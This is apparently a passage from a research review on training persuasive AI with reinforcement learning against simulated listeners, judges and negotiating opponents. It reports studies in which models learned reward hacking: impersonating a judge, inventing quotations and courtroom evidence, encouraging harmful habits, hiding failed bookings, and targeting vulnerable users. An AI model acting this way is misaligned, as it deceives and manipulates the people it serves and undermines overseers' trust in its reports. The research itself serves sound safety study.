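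The next table shows the rise in agreement, in points out of 100, after each side had spoken three times, averaged over three collections of topics.

| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| with RL | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| with RL and belief forecasts | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
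| with RL | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| with RL and belief forecasts | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 31.4 |

Most of the gains transferred, and the better of the two small persuaders beat GPT-4o with all three listeners. The exception is plain RL on Qwen2.5-3B, which gained 6 points with the training listener and lost 5 with Phi-4. The same reward and training listener improved the Llama persuader by 9 points with Phi-4. So whether a gain transfers can depend on the starting model, and a developer who tested only on Llama-3.1-8B would have missed the loss.

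Adding the belief forecasts to the untrained Qwen persuader's prompt did not help: its score with Qwen2.5-7B went from 8.4 to 8.2. After training, the forecasts helped a great deal with Qwen2.5-7B, but when the listener was Llama, the Qwen persuader did slightly worse with them than without them, possibly because the classifier had learned only Qwen's reactions. With two larger listeners, the Qwen persuader's average rose from 2.5 to 12.1 (Qwen3-Next-80B) and from 4.8 to 10.8 (GPT-4o-mini), though plain RL did just as well with GPT-4o-mini.

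Plain RL also worked poorly in longer conversations. When Han and colleagues let each side speak ten times, the persuader trained without forecasts stopped improving and ended only about 1 point ahead of the untrained model, while the version with forecasts ended about 12 points ahead. The plain version had started to repeat itself late in training, despite the penalty.

The researchers also asked human experts to read 100 of these conversations and infer the persuadee's final opinion. The experts' answers matched the persuadee's own report 78% of the time, which is good evidence that the reported opinion fits what the persuadee said in the conversation. The result doesn't show whether a person who heard the same arguments would have said the same things.

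This training takes little computing power. A full run of 200 steps takes about 22 hours on five graphics cards, at the reported speed of about 400 seconds a step.

### A reward for every turn

Liu and colleagues wanted a finer signal than a stated opinion, so their method, PROBE-RPO, takes the reward from the probabilities inside the persuadee model. In one of their test conversations, a laboratory manager must persuade a senior scientist to preregister and replicate a result before submitting it to a journal, and the scientist has a hidden profile that makes them resist any kind of pressure.

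1. On the third turn, the persuader proposes a concrete 30-day plan with no forms or committees, and the persuadee replies.
2. In a copy of the conversation, the software asks its three yes/no questions: whether the persuader understands the persuadee's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the persuadee is now more open to the proposal.
3. The score for understanding (the probability of "yes" minus that of "no") jumps from −0.98 to +0.99 and the score for openness from −0.96 to +1.00, but the score for persuasiveness only creeps up from −1.00 to −0.64.
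4. The average therefore goes from −0.98 to +0.45. Half of that change, about 0.72, is the reward for the turn.
5. In training, the software halves these rewards again and credits each turn with everything gained from that point to the end, compared with the average turn in the four attempts at the scenario. It then adds the credit for how the whole conversation turned out.

The persuader can't increase its total reward by prolonging a conversation, because the changes always add up to half the difference between the last average and the first. In 83% of readings, the persuadee was almost certain of its answer, so the signal from each question is closer to binary than continuous.

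The per-turn reward helps because outcome rewards alone often give GRPO no training signal. With outcome rewards only, all four attempts earned the same reward in 21% of groups, so GRPO had no differences to learn from. With the per-turn reward, that share fell to 10%, and most of those groups still contained useful differences between turns.

On 120 new scenarios with the training listener, the untrained persuader won full acceptance in 5% of conversations. Training on outcomes and a judge's score raised that to 36%, and the per-turn reward raised it to 53%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without this training, reached 26%. Nearly all of the improvement came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision. Outright refusals rose from 4% to 9%.

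The trained persuader opens about 80% of its conversations with a question about the other side's concerns and turns to concrete plans later. The paper presents this as something RL discovered, but every persuader's prompt already advised it to diagnose first, so the training may mainly have taught a small model to follow its prompt.

The researchers then replaced the listener on 60 of the scenarios. With Qwen3-14B as the listener, the trained persuader won full acceptance in 52% of them, compared with 23% for the best untrained rival. The figures were 75% and 38% with GPT-5.6 Luna, and 45% and 28% with Claude Haiku 4.5. This is the widest transfer in the five studies, but there are reasons for caution.

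- The untrained Qwen3-4B was not part of this comparison, so the gain from training is unknown for the new listeners. Its larger relative Qwen3-14B managed only 12% and 10% with them, so the gain is probably large.
- If conditional acceptances count as well, the trained persuader and GPT-5.6 Luna tie at 77% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the listener.
- All three listeners follow the same written rules. The rules tell them to refuse vague promises, to end a conversation that goes in circles and to accept once every concern is resolved. A persuader that has learned to satisfy this rulebook will do well with any model that follows it.

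The models also play the same characters differently. The trained persuader won over characters who felt that the proposal threatened their identity 65% of the time when Qwen3-14B played them, 80% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 30% with Claude Haiku 4.5. How much a character resists evidently depends a lot on the model playing it, as well as on the written profile.

Liu and colleagues found overoptimisation within their own simulator when they doubled the weight of the per-turn reward. Between the 60th and the 80th update, acceptance in training rose while acceptance on new scenarios fell from 25% to 18%, though the listener was the same model in both. An analysis of 5,108 of the persuaders' messages suggests that the persuader was learning to make the listener feel understood without getting it to agree. Spelling out who would do what by when raised the chance of acceptance by 16 percentage points,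 more than any other move, but earned the lowest per-turn reward. Open questions earned the highest and had no clear effect on acceptance.

### Simulations tied to human records

Two of the studies connect the simulation to records of real people. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* draws on the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. The persuader acts as the prosecution and presents the evidence from a trial over three rounds, while GPT-5-mini acts as the court. The reward is the increase in the court's probability of guilt from a starting point of 0.5, so the maximum reward is 0.5.

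The researchers told GPT-5-mini to follow a particular rule for changing its mind. One family of rules, named after the economist David Grether, generalises Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{innocent} \mid \text{evidence})} = \left(\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{guilty})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{innocent})}\right)^{\beta} \left(\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

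With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, this is Bayes' rule. If $\beta$ is above 1, the court overreacts to evidence, and if $\alpha$ is below 1, it neglects its prior belief. Suppose the court starts at even odds and hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. A Bayesian court would then put the probability of guilt at 80%, and a court with $\beta = 2$ would put it at 94%. Other rules keep the court close to its starting belief, make it discount evidence it does not want to accept, or make it favour evidence that forms a coherent story.

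One set of persuaders trained only against Bayesian courts and another against a mixture of rules. On 100 held-out games with mixed courts, the results were as follows:

| Persuader | Untrained | Trained on Bayesian courts | Trained on mixed courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

GPT-5-mini scored 0.41 as a persuader, so the small models outscored the much stronger model that had played the court in their training. But the test resembled the mixed training, which gave the models trained that way an advantage. Many scores were also close to the maximum of 0.5, which makes it hard to tell good persuaders from excellent ones.

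A harder test used Grether rules that the researchers had fitted to real verdicts. Mixed training raised Llama's score from 0.26 to 0.44 and Qwen's from 0.20 to 0.34, but lowered Mistral's slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39. Training with a variety of listeners therefore seems to help, though not for every model. GPT-5-mini played the court throughout, so these results concern transfer between ways of reasoning, not between listener models.

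The same paper compares simulated verdicts with those of a real court. The researchers had a language model rate the strength of the evidence in 56,623 cases from 446 court sessions, then fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and a threshold for conviction to each session's verdicts. They prompted seven models to judge cases from ten of the sessions, using either the fitted formula or a written description of a judge who reasons that way. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the real verdict 80% of the time with the formula and 71% with the description. GPT-5.4 matched it 78% of the time with the formula and 74% with the description. The formula raised agreement with the real verdicts by about 5 to 9 percentage points for five of the seven models and slightly lowered it for the two Llama models.

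This is a check against human decisions, but a limited one. The formulas had been fitted to verdicts from the same sessions, which gave them an advantage. GPT-5-mini, which acted as the court in the training runs, was not among the seven models. Predicting a verdict from all the evidence is also a different task from predicting how far a skilled presentation of that evidence would shift the verdict.

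*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* starts from 1,017 real online conversations in which one person asked another to give to the charity Save the Children. At each turn, the persuader picks one of 27 strategies, such as an appeal to logic or praise for the listener, and the software normally retrieves a suitable line from the human conversations rather than writing a new one. The D3QN algorithm learns to estimate how much future reward each strategy will bring. The persuader also receives an 81-number estimate of the listener's personality, which the software updates at every turn.

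Versions with the personality estimate generally earned more reward over 240 simulated conversations, but that reward only weakly predicts what people did. It comes from three small networks trained on the human conversations, which explain 1.5% of the variation in agreement, 15.5% in donations and 6.3% in changes of mind. In the toy model of best-of-$n$ selection, a score that explains 15.5% of the variation gets about 39% of the gain that a perfect score would, and one that explains 1.5% gets about 12%. The simulated donors weren't always convincing either. In the paper's sample dialogue, the persuader asks the donor how much it would like to give, and the donor replies as if it were collecting the money, asking whether $2 "would feel comfortable". The study didn't test the persuader on a new simulator or on people, so it shows at most that the persuader learned to score well on its own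 reward networks.

### What transfer between simulators proves

Testing a persuader on a different simulated listener screens out tricks that work on only one model, and the Phi-4 result shows that a persuader can fail this test. But passing it is much weaker evidence that the persuader would sway people, because language models learn from similar text and tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. In one set of tests, two models from different companies with no known connection agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones, so switching to better simulators may not make their errors more independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong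 option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

The toy model shows what a correlation like that would do to a transfer test. There, the simulator picked the best of 12 messages and predicted a gain of 8.1 pp, but the real gain was 2.9 pp. Suppose a developer checks the chosen message with a second simulator of the same quality, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two simulators' errors. On average, the second simulator confirms this share of the predicted gain:

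$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \rho\,\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{score}}^2}$$

If the errors are independent, the second simulator predicts 2.9 pp, which is the real gain. If their correlation is 0.77, it predicts about 6.9 pp, and the developer would conclude that 85% of the gain had transferred when only 36% would transfer to people. The 0.77 comes from forecasting, and the correlation for reactions to arguments could be higher or lower. The large differences between listeners in how easily they are persuaded don't rule out a high correlation, because two models can differ in how far they move and still be swayed by the same tactics.

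One weakness that simulated listeners probably share is trust in claims that nobody can check. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* reports a test in which a model playing a con artist invented a watchdog's report and a sponsor who would match donations. The simulated target, instructed to reason by Bayes' rule, called the evidence credible and offered $20, then $30. Some people would do the same and many would not, but a second language model that also offered money would not help a developer estimate what proportion of people would.

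The trained models in these studies also had at most 8 billion parameters, and before training several performed much worse than the larger models they were compared with. Some of their gains may be in basic skills that a frontier model already has, such as staying on topic and asking for a decision. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much RL would improve a persuader that starts near the level of a human expert.

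## Training against simulated opponents in debate and negotiation

An invented statistic can win over a simulated listener because nobody else in the conversation has a reason to challenge it. Developers can add a second persuader that is rewarded when the first one fails. In a typical debate set-up, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge reads both arguments. If the judge gives the first debater's answer a probability of $r$, that debater's reward is $r$ and its opponent's is $1-r$. This makes false claims riskier, because the opponent can raise its own reward by exposing them.

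In self-play, both sides are copies of one model, so the opponent improves during training. Self-play made Go and chess programs far stronger than the best human players. But a debater wins by convincing a fallible judge, whereas the rules of Go determine the winner.

Negotiation needs no judge. The opponent is also the persuadee, and the reward comes from the terms of the deal.

### Bargaining with a copy

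*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reports an early experiment in which two players chat about how to divide some books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The researchers trained a small network to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then used RL to raise its score against a copy of itself.

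When they updated both copies, the language drifted away from human English, since a reward based only on points did nothing to keep the wording understandable to people. The researchers therefore froze the opponent and followed every four RL updates with one update on human conversations. They also had the agent plan ahead by drafting 10 messages, simulating five continuations of the conversation for each, and sending the message with the best expected score.

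| Agent | Score against the simulated opponent | Score against people | People's score | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 77% |
| RL | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67% |
| Imitation and planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72% |
| RL and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57% |

RL raised the agent's score by 1.7 points in simulation but lowered it by 0.4 points against people. The imitation model it trained against conceded too easily, which probably rewarded a stubbornness that real people would not tolerate. The agent with both RL and planning outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2, but it scored no higher than the plain imitator had. It came out ahead because its partners scored less than the imitator's had. Without being designed to, some agents also learned to feign interest in a worthless item so that they could concede it later.

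In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the same game. In each round, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the conversations with above-average scores. Over ten rounds, its score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 with people.

That is far better transfer than in 2017, but the model mostly learned to finish the game. The share of games with people that ended in a valid deal rose from 13% to 77%, and the researchers found little sign of better negotiating tactics. Fine-tuning on 300 human games, without self-play, gave a score of 4.8 with people. Another version, which started from games played by GPT-4, scored 5.8 with people after two rounds of self-play but only 3.6 after a third. Its self-play score fell only from 5.8 to 5.6, so a developer watching the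 simulation would have had almost no warning of the drop with people.

Liao and colleagues also tried a version in which one player's gain was the other's loss. The model learned to reach deals with itself but did not improve against GPT-4. Theory predicts difficulty in this setting, because a rational player has no reason to believe an opponent whose interests are exactly opposed to their own. Debate avoids this problem by having the debaters address their arguments to a third party who wants the right answer.

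### Did Cicero persuade anyone?

The most famous negotiating system is Cicero, which Meta's Fundamental AI Research Diplomacy Team described in 2022 in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. In Diplomacy, seven players make private, non-binding agreements and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Cicero predicted the other players' moves with models based on human games and planned its own moves in response. A language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

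Those results do not show how much the messages contributed, since a player with excellent tactics could win with mediocre diplomacy. To investigate this, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen new games between Cicero and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, with over 200 hours of human play. They annotated the messages to separate talk about moves from the moves players made. Cicero consistently outplayed people, but it was weak at persuasion and deception, and the researchers concluded that it relied on strategy to win. Its wins are therefore good evidence that planning against models of people can work on real people, but they do little to establish superhuman persuasion.

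### What an opponent does for the judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so training models to win would also train them to tell the truth. If so, training would make a debater more convincing mainly when it is right.

A persuader with no opponent offers no such protection. Researchers call it a consultant and assign it the right answer half the time. If it convinces the judge in a share $w_{\text{right}}$ of cases when it is right and $w_{\text{wrong}}$ when it is wrong, then

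$$\text{judge's accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w_{\text{right}} + 1 - w_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

If a consultant wins 90% of the time when it is right and 80% when it is wrong, the judge is 55% accurate. The judge's accuracy drops to chance, 50%, if the consultant always wins.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared debate with consultancy on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judge could not, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations really appeared in the text. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive by best-of-n selection instead of training. These were the judges' accuracies with GPT-4-Turbo making the arguments and choosing the best of 16 drafts:

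| Judges | No arguments | Consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The study also found that, across 20 debaters of varying strength, language-model judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when consultants were more persuasive. Selection helped consultants most when they were defending wrong answers, perhaps because the models were already good at defending right ones. The human judges' 88% accuracy shows that people can judge well with very persuasive debaters, but it doesn't show that their accuracy rises as debaters improve.

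The design also depended on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story and the judge would have no way to find out.

Even the favourable trend leaves room for debaters to become more convincing when wrong. The study rated persuasiveness on the Elo scale, with separate ratings for arguing the right and the wrong answer:

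$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_{\text{right}} - R_{\text{wrong}})/400}}$$

A debater's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If training adds 300 points to both debaters, as when two copies of a model debate each other, the judge's accuracy stays the same. But suppose defending the right answer is worth 200 points, so that the judge is correct 76% of the time when the debaters are equally skilled. A debater with an extra 300 points of skill would then beat an untrained opponent 64% of the time while defending the wrong answer. Outside the laboratory, a persuader may face a much weaker opponent or none at all.

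### Training debaters through self-play

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on the same kind of reading task, instead of relying on selection. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to act as the judge, partly because the original version had agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

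1. Whenever it was the debater's turn, the software drew two different speeches.
2. It played out the debate from each speech and recorded the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer.
3. The average confidence after each speech became that speech's reward.
4. Direct preference optimisation, an algorithm that learns from comparisons, then made the better speech more probable.

The debater's win rate against earlier and later versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy in self-play debates rose by 4 percentage points, although the reward did not favour correct answers. Training a consultant with the same judge also raised its win rate, from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

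The two kinds of training also taught different habits. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultant appeared to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The researchers also used GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, as a judge. The debater versions' win rates with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with the original judge, compared with 0.51 for the consultant versions. Training against an opponent may therefore steer a persuader away from tricks that work on only one judge. That could also make it more persuasive without an opponent, though the experiment did not test this on people, and the two judges, both OpenAI models, are likely to share some weaknesses.

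Most of the benefit of debate seems to have come from showing the judge both cases, rather than from one debater exposing the other's errors. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant and 75% when it read separate speeches from two consultants on opposite sides. In debates where each side could answer the other, accuracy was 77%. The judge was just as accurate when debaters gave only one speech each, with no chance to reply, as when they gave two.

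In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) similarly found that, on code and logic problems, a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening stance, and rebuttals made no difference.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n selection on 28 questions as a lower-compute substitute for RL. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that a weak judge rated highest raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. When the judge was also shown a critique, this effect disappeared, but selecting the most damaging critiques brought no clear further gain.

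### When the opponent cheats too

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent training experiment. At Google DeepMind, the researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A smaller, frozen model read each exchange and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. Only the researchers saw the true answers. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

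With no critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. With a critic, this behaviour did not become dominant, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

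In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this. When the researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and shortening its answers, the critic began to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the question. A prompt telling the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because training rewarded the critic for attacking them.

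In another test, which bears directly on whether persuasive skill favours the truth, the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly. The same model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded it for that alone, so the slow progress was not due to an inability to recognise correct solutions. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from them.

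Tactics for winning over a judge also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The gap between rewards on training and unseen problems was much smaller when the rewards came from a model judge than when they were based on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If that holds for persuasion, a tactic learned on a few hundred topics could work on thousands, provided people share the weakness it exploits.

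### Verdicts from models and from people

Questions with no agreed answer need another test of honesty. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their opinions on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept 145 on which the models gave stable answers. The models then debated both sides without extra training. All four won more often when defending their own opinion. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which side the debating model favoured, it rated those against the model's own opinion as clearer and more relevant.

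The judge's opinions could explain the first result more simply than any persuasive effect of sincerity. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate, and it chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If it shared the debaters' opinions, they would win more often on their own side even without persuading it. The better ratings for insincere arguments fit this explanation.

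The most ambitious claim about debating skill also rests on verdicts from model judges. Roush and colleagues called DeepDebater "superpersuasive" after Gemini judged it the winner of 85% of 20 simulated rounds against human-written cases. The win rate was 80% when Claude judged the transcripts, and they report 83% for GPT-4.1, which is not a whole number of rounds out of 20. Even if Gemini's verdicts were perfect, 17 wins in 20 would be compatible with a true win rate between about 62% and 97%.

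Five experienced debate coaches rated three of the system's arguments and three by people, without knowing which were which. They scored the system's arguments higher for quality (4.3 against 3.7 out of 5) and accuracy. This is a good result for written arguments, but the coaches did not judge a full round, and no human team responded to the system's arguments.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used people as judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 participants for a set of experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with no software to verify their quotations. The participants' accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. With a single consultant instead of two debaters,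 it went from 51% to 49%.

Debate helped people, but the false side still won 42% of the verdicts. The truth had a much larger advantage in Khan and colleagues' study, where judges could rely on verified quotations and were 88% accurate. Model judges were not a consistent guide to the human result. On the same material, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall from 85% to 79%.

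Claude Opus 4.5 had no special debate training in this experiment, and the debaters that Arnesen's and Kenton's teams trained faced only model judges. So none of these experiments shows whether training to win debates makes a model more persuasive to people, or whether any gain would help true claims more than false ones. The human evidence is less reassuring for persuaders without an opponent, since RL on human approval has made some models' wrong answers more convincing.

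## Reward hacking in training with simulated users

An opponent can expose a debater's false claims, but most persuaders and assistants in simulated training face only a listener, whose reaction determines the reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports an early and detailed test of what a chatbot learns under those conditions. The researchers trained it to please simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

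### Training on simulated approval

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already been through safety training. Each round of training had four steps.

1. The chatbot talked to simulated users, whose opening situations came from a stock of about 128,000 that another language model had written.
2. A rating model took the user's point of view and scored each reply from 1 to 10. In three of the four settings, the rating model was itself a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
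3. The software treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), an algorithm that learns from separate good and bad examples, made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

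| Setting | What led to good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling | Support for the habit | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Silence about the error | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the booking |
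| Advice: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead |
| Politics: a user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The advice setting is the most relevant to persuasion because its users had not made up their minds. Users who went ahead with what they were considering gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so persuading them to go ahead earned the chatbot more reward, even though the researchers did not reward persuasion itself. A developer who only wants satisfied users could therefore train a persuader by accident.

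### Singling out a vulnerable minority

Most people would not approve of a therapist who encouraged an addiction, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. Each user had a short profile, like the notes a chatbot with a memory might keep. The profiles of vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and the researchers set up these users' ratings so that harmful encouragement could score well. The other users' profiles suggested independence, and these users did not reward such encouragement.

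Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Such a small group is enough if the chatbot can tell who belongs to it. Suppose encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the chatbot can't tell them apart from the rest, encouraging everyone changes the average rating by $0.02 \times 3 - 0.98 \times 3 = -2.88$ points. If the profile reveals who is vulnerable, encouraging only those users gains 3 points each time, however rare they are. A smaller group gives the algorithm fewer examples to learn from, but it does not change which behaviour gets the highest ratings.

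The chatbot also learned to target vulnerable users without being told they were gullible. In one follow-up, the user profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful. In another follow-up, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

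Targeting like this could raise a persuader's average effect in simulation without making it any better at persuading most people. How much of the gain survived outside the simulation would depend on whether the cues also predict vulnerability in real people. Signs of loneliness or dependence might, unlike a favourite colour.

### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, but even at 75% of the data, these did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The examples did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was. Those tests were a poor guide anyway, since the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original model when 2% of users were vulnerable.

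The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before each update. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

In the booking setting, the filter backfired. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead tried to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter's instructions stated that users could not see the error and that hiding it was deceptive, but the filter still let many of these conversations through. Users would eventually discover that a booking they had been promised did not exist, but they might never realise that the chatbot had talked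 them out of one to avoid admitting an error.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers gave a trained chatbot a private space to think before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The researchers acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic. The booking tool fails every time, and users who take up a harmful activity have a good experience. They simulated the users because repeatedly deploying such chatbots to real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They claim that this behaviour can emerge, not that it will emerge at any particular rate, and the 2% result supports that claim because it requires only a few users to reward bad advice. But because the researchers decided in advance how the vulnerable users would react, the experiment can't measure how many real people would react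 that way, or how much the chatbot's encouragement would change what they do.

### Invented evidence in court

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded persuasion directly, whereas Williams and colleagues rewarded approval. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to play the prosecutor for three rounds, using criminal trials from the same Old Bailey records as the courtroom experiments above. A larger Qwen model played a sceptical juror who started with a 0.1 probability of guilt, so that probability could rise by at most 0.9. After 100 RL updates, the average increase had gone from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller persuader and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one.

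Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count invented facts. The persuaders made up about one per game before training and more than six afterwards, despite instructions in their prompt to be honest. In a case from a collection of trials that ends in 1913, the trained persuader cited surveillance video from a pub. It also told the juror what to conclude, saying that the evidence pushed the probability of guilt "to over 90%".

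The juror's instructions probably made both tactics more effective than they would be with people. The instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and they required the juror to state its belief as a number, which the persuader could supply. A human juror would have no such instructions and would probably doubt the video.

But false evidence also works on people. The same model played both the juror and the auditor, and as auditor it could find the inventions because it had the full list of evidence. Human reviewers checked the auditor's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. The juror's main weakness was that it couldn't check what it heard, and people often can't either.

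Honest tactics could also have raised the reward. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games, adjusting for differences between cases, prompts and models. Logical appeals were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, along with false information, distortion of real evidence and pressure on the juror's beliefs, and the reward did not distinguish among these tactics.

The researchers then reduced the reward by 0.3 for each type of misconduct the auditor found. The table shows how much training changed both the number of types of misconduct per game and the increase in the juror's belief. The rows do not all start from the same point, so comparisons between them are rough.

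| Training | Misconduct, 4B | Belief increase, 4B | Misconduct, 8B | Belief increase, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for belief only | up more than 25% | up 76% | up more than 25% | up 132% |
| With penalty | down 57% | up 27% | down 55% | up 26% |
| With penalty, after learning from clean examples by GPT-5.4-mini | down 72% | up 31% | down 61% | up 49% |

A large part of the unrestricted gain therefore seems to have depended on misconduct. That share may be smaller than the table suggests, because the penalised persuaders may not have explored enough to find the best honest arguments. The 8-billion-parameter model gained almost twice as much under the penalty when it was first trained on good examples. The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced false or distorted evidence.

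Persuaders given clean examples but no penalty soon went back to misconduct under RL. Teaching persuaders to recognise invented facts made them almost perfect at it, but they committed about as much misconduct as before.

### Which exploits could work on people

Some exploits would be useless outside the simulation. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers trained a model to continue conversations, using a small, 3-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The model learned to repeat recent lines word for word and to put several alternative replies in brackets, both of which a person would find strange. It also wrote overlong replies and kept reaffirming what the other speaker had said, which might please some people if done sparingly.

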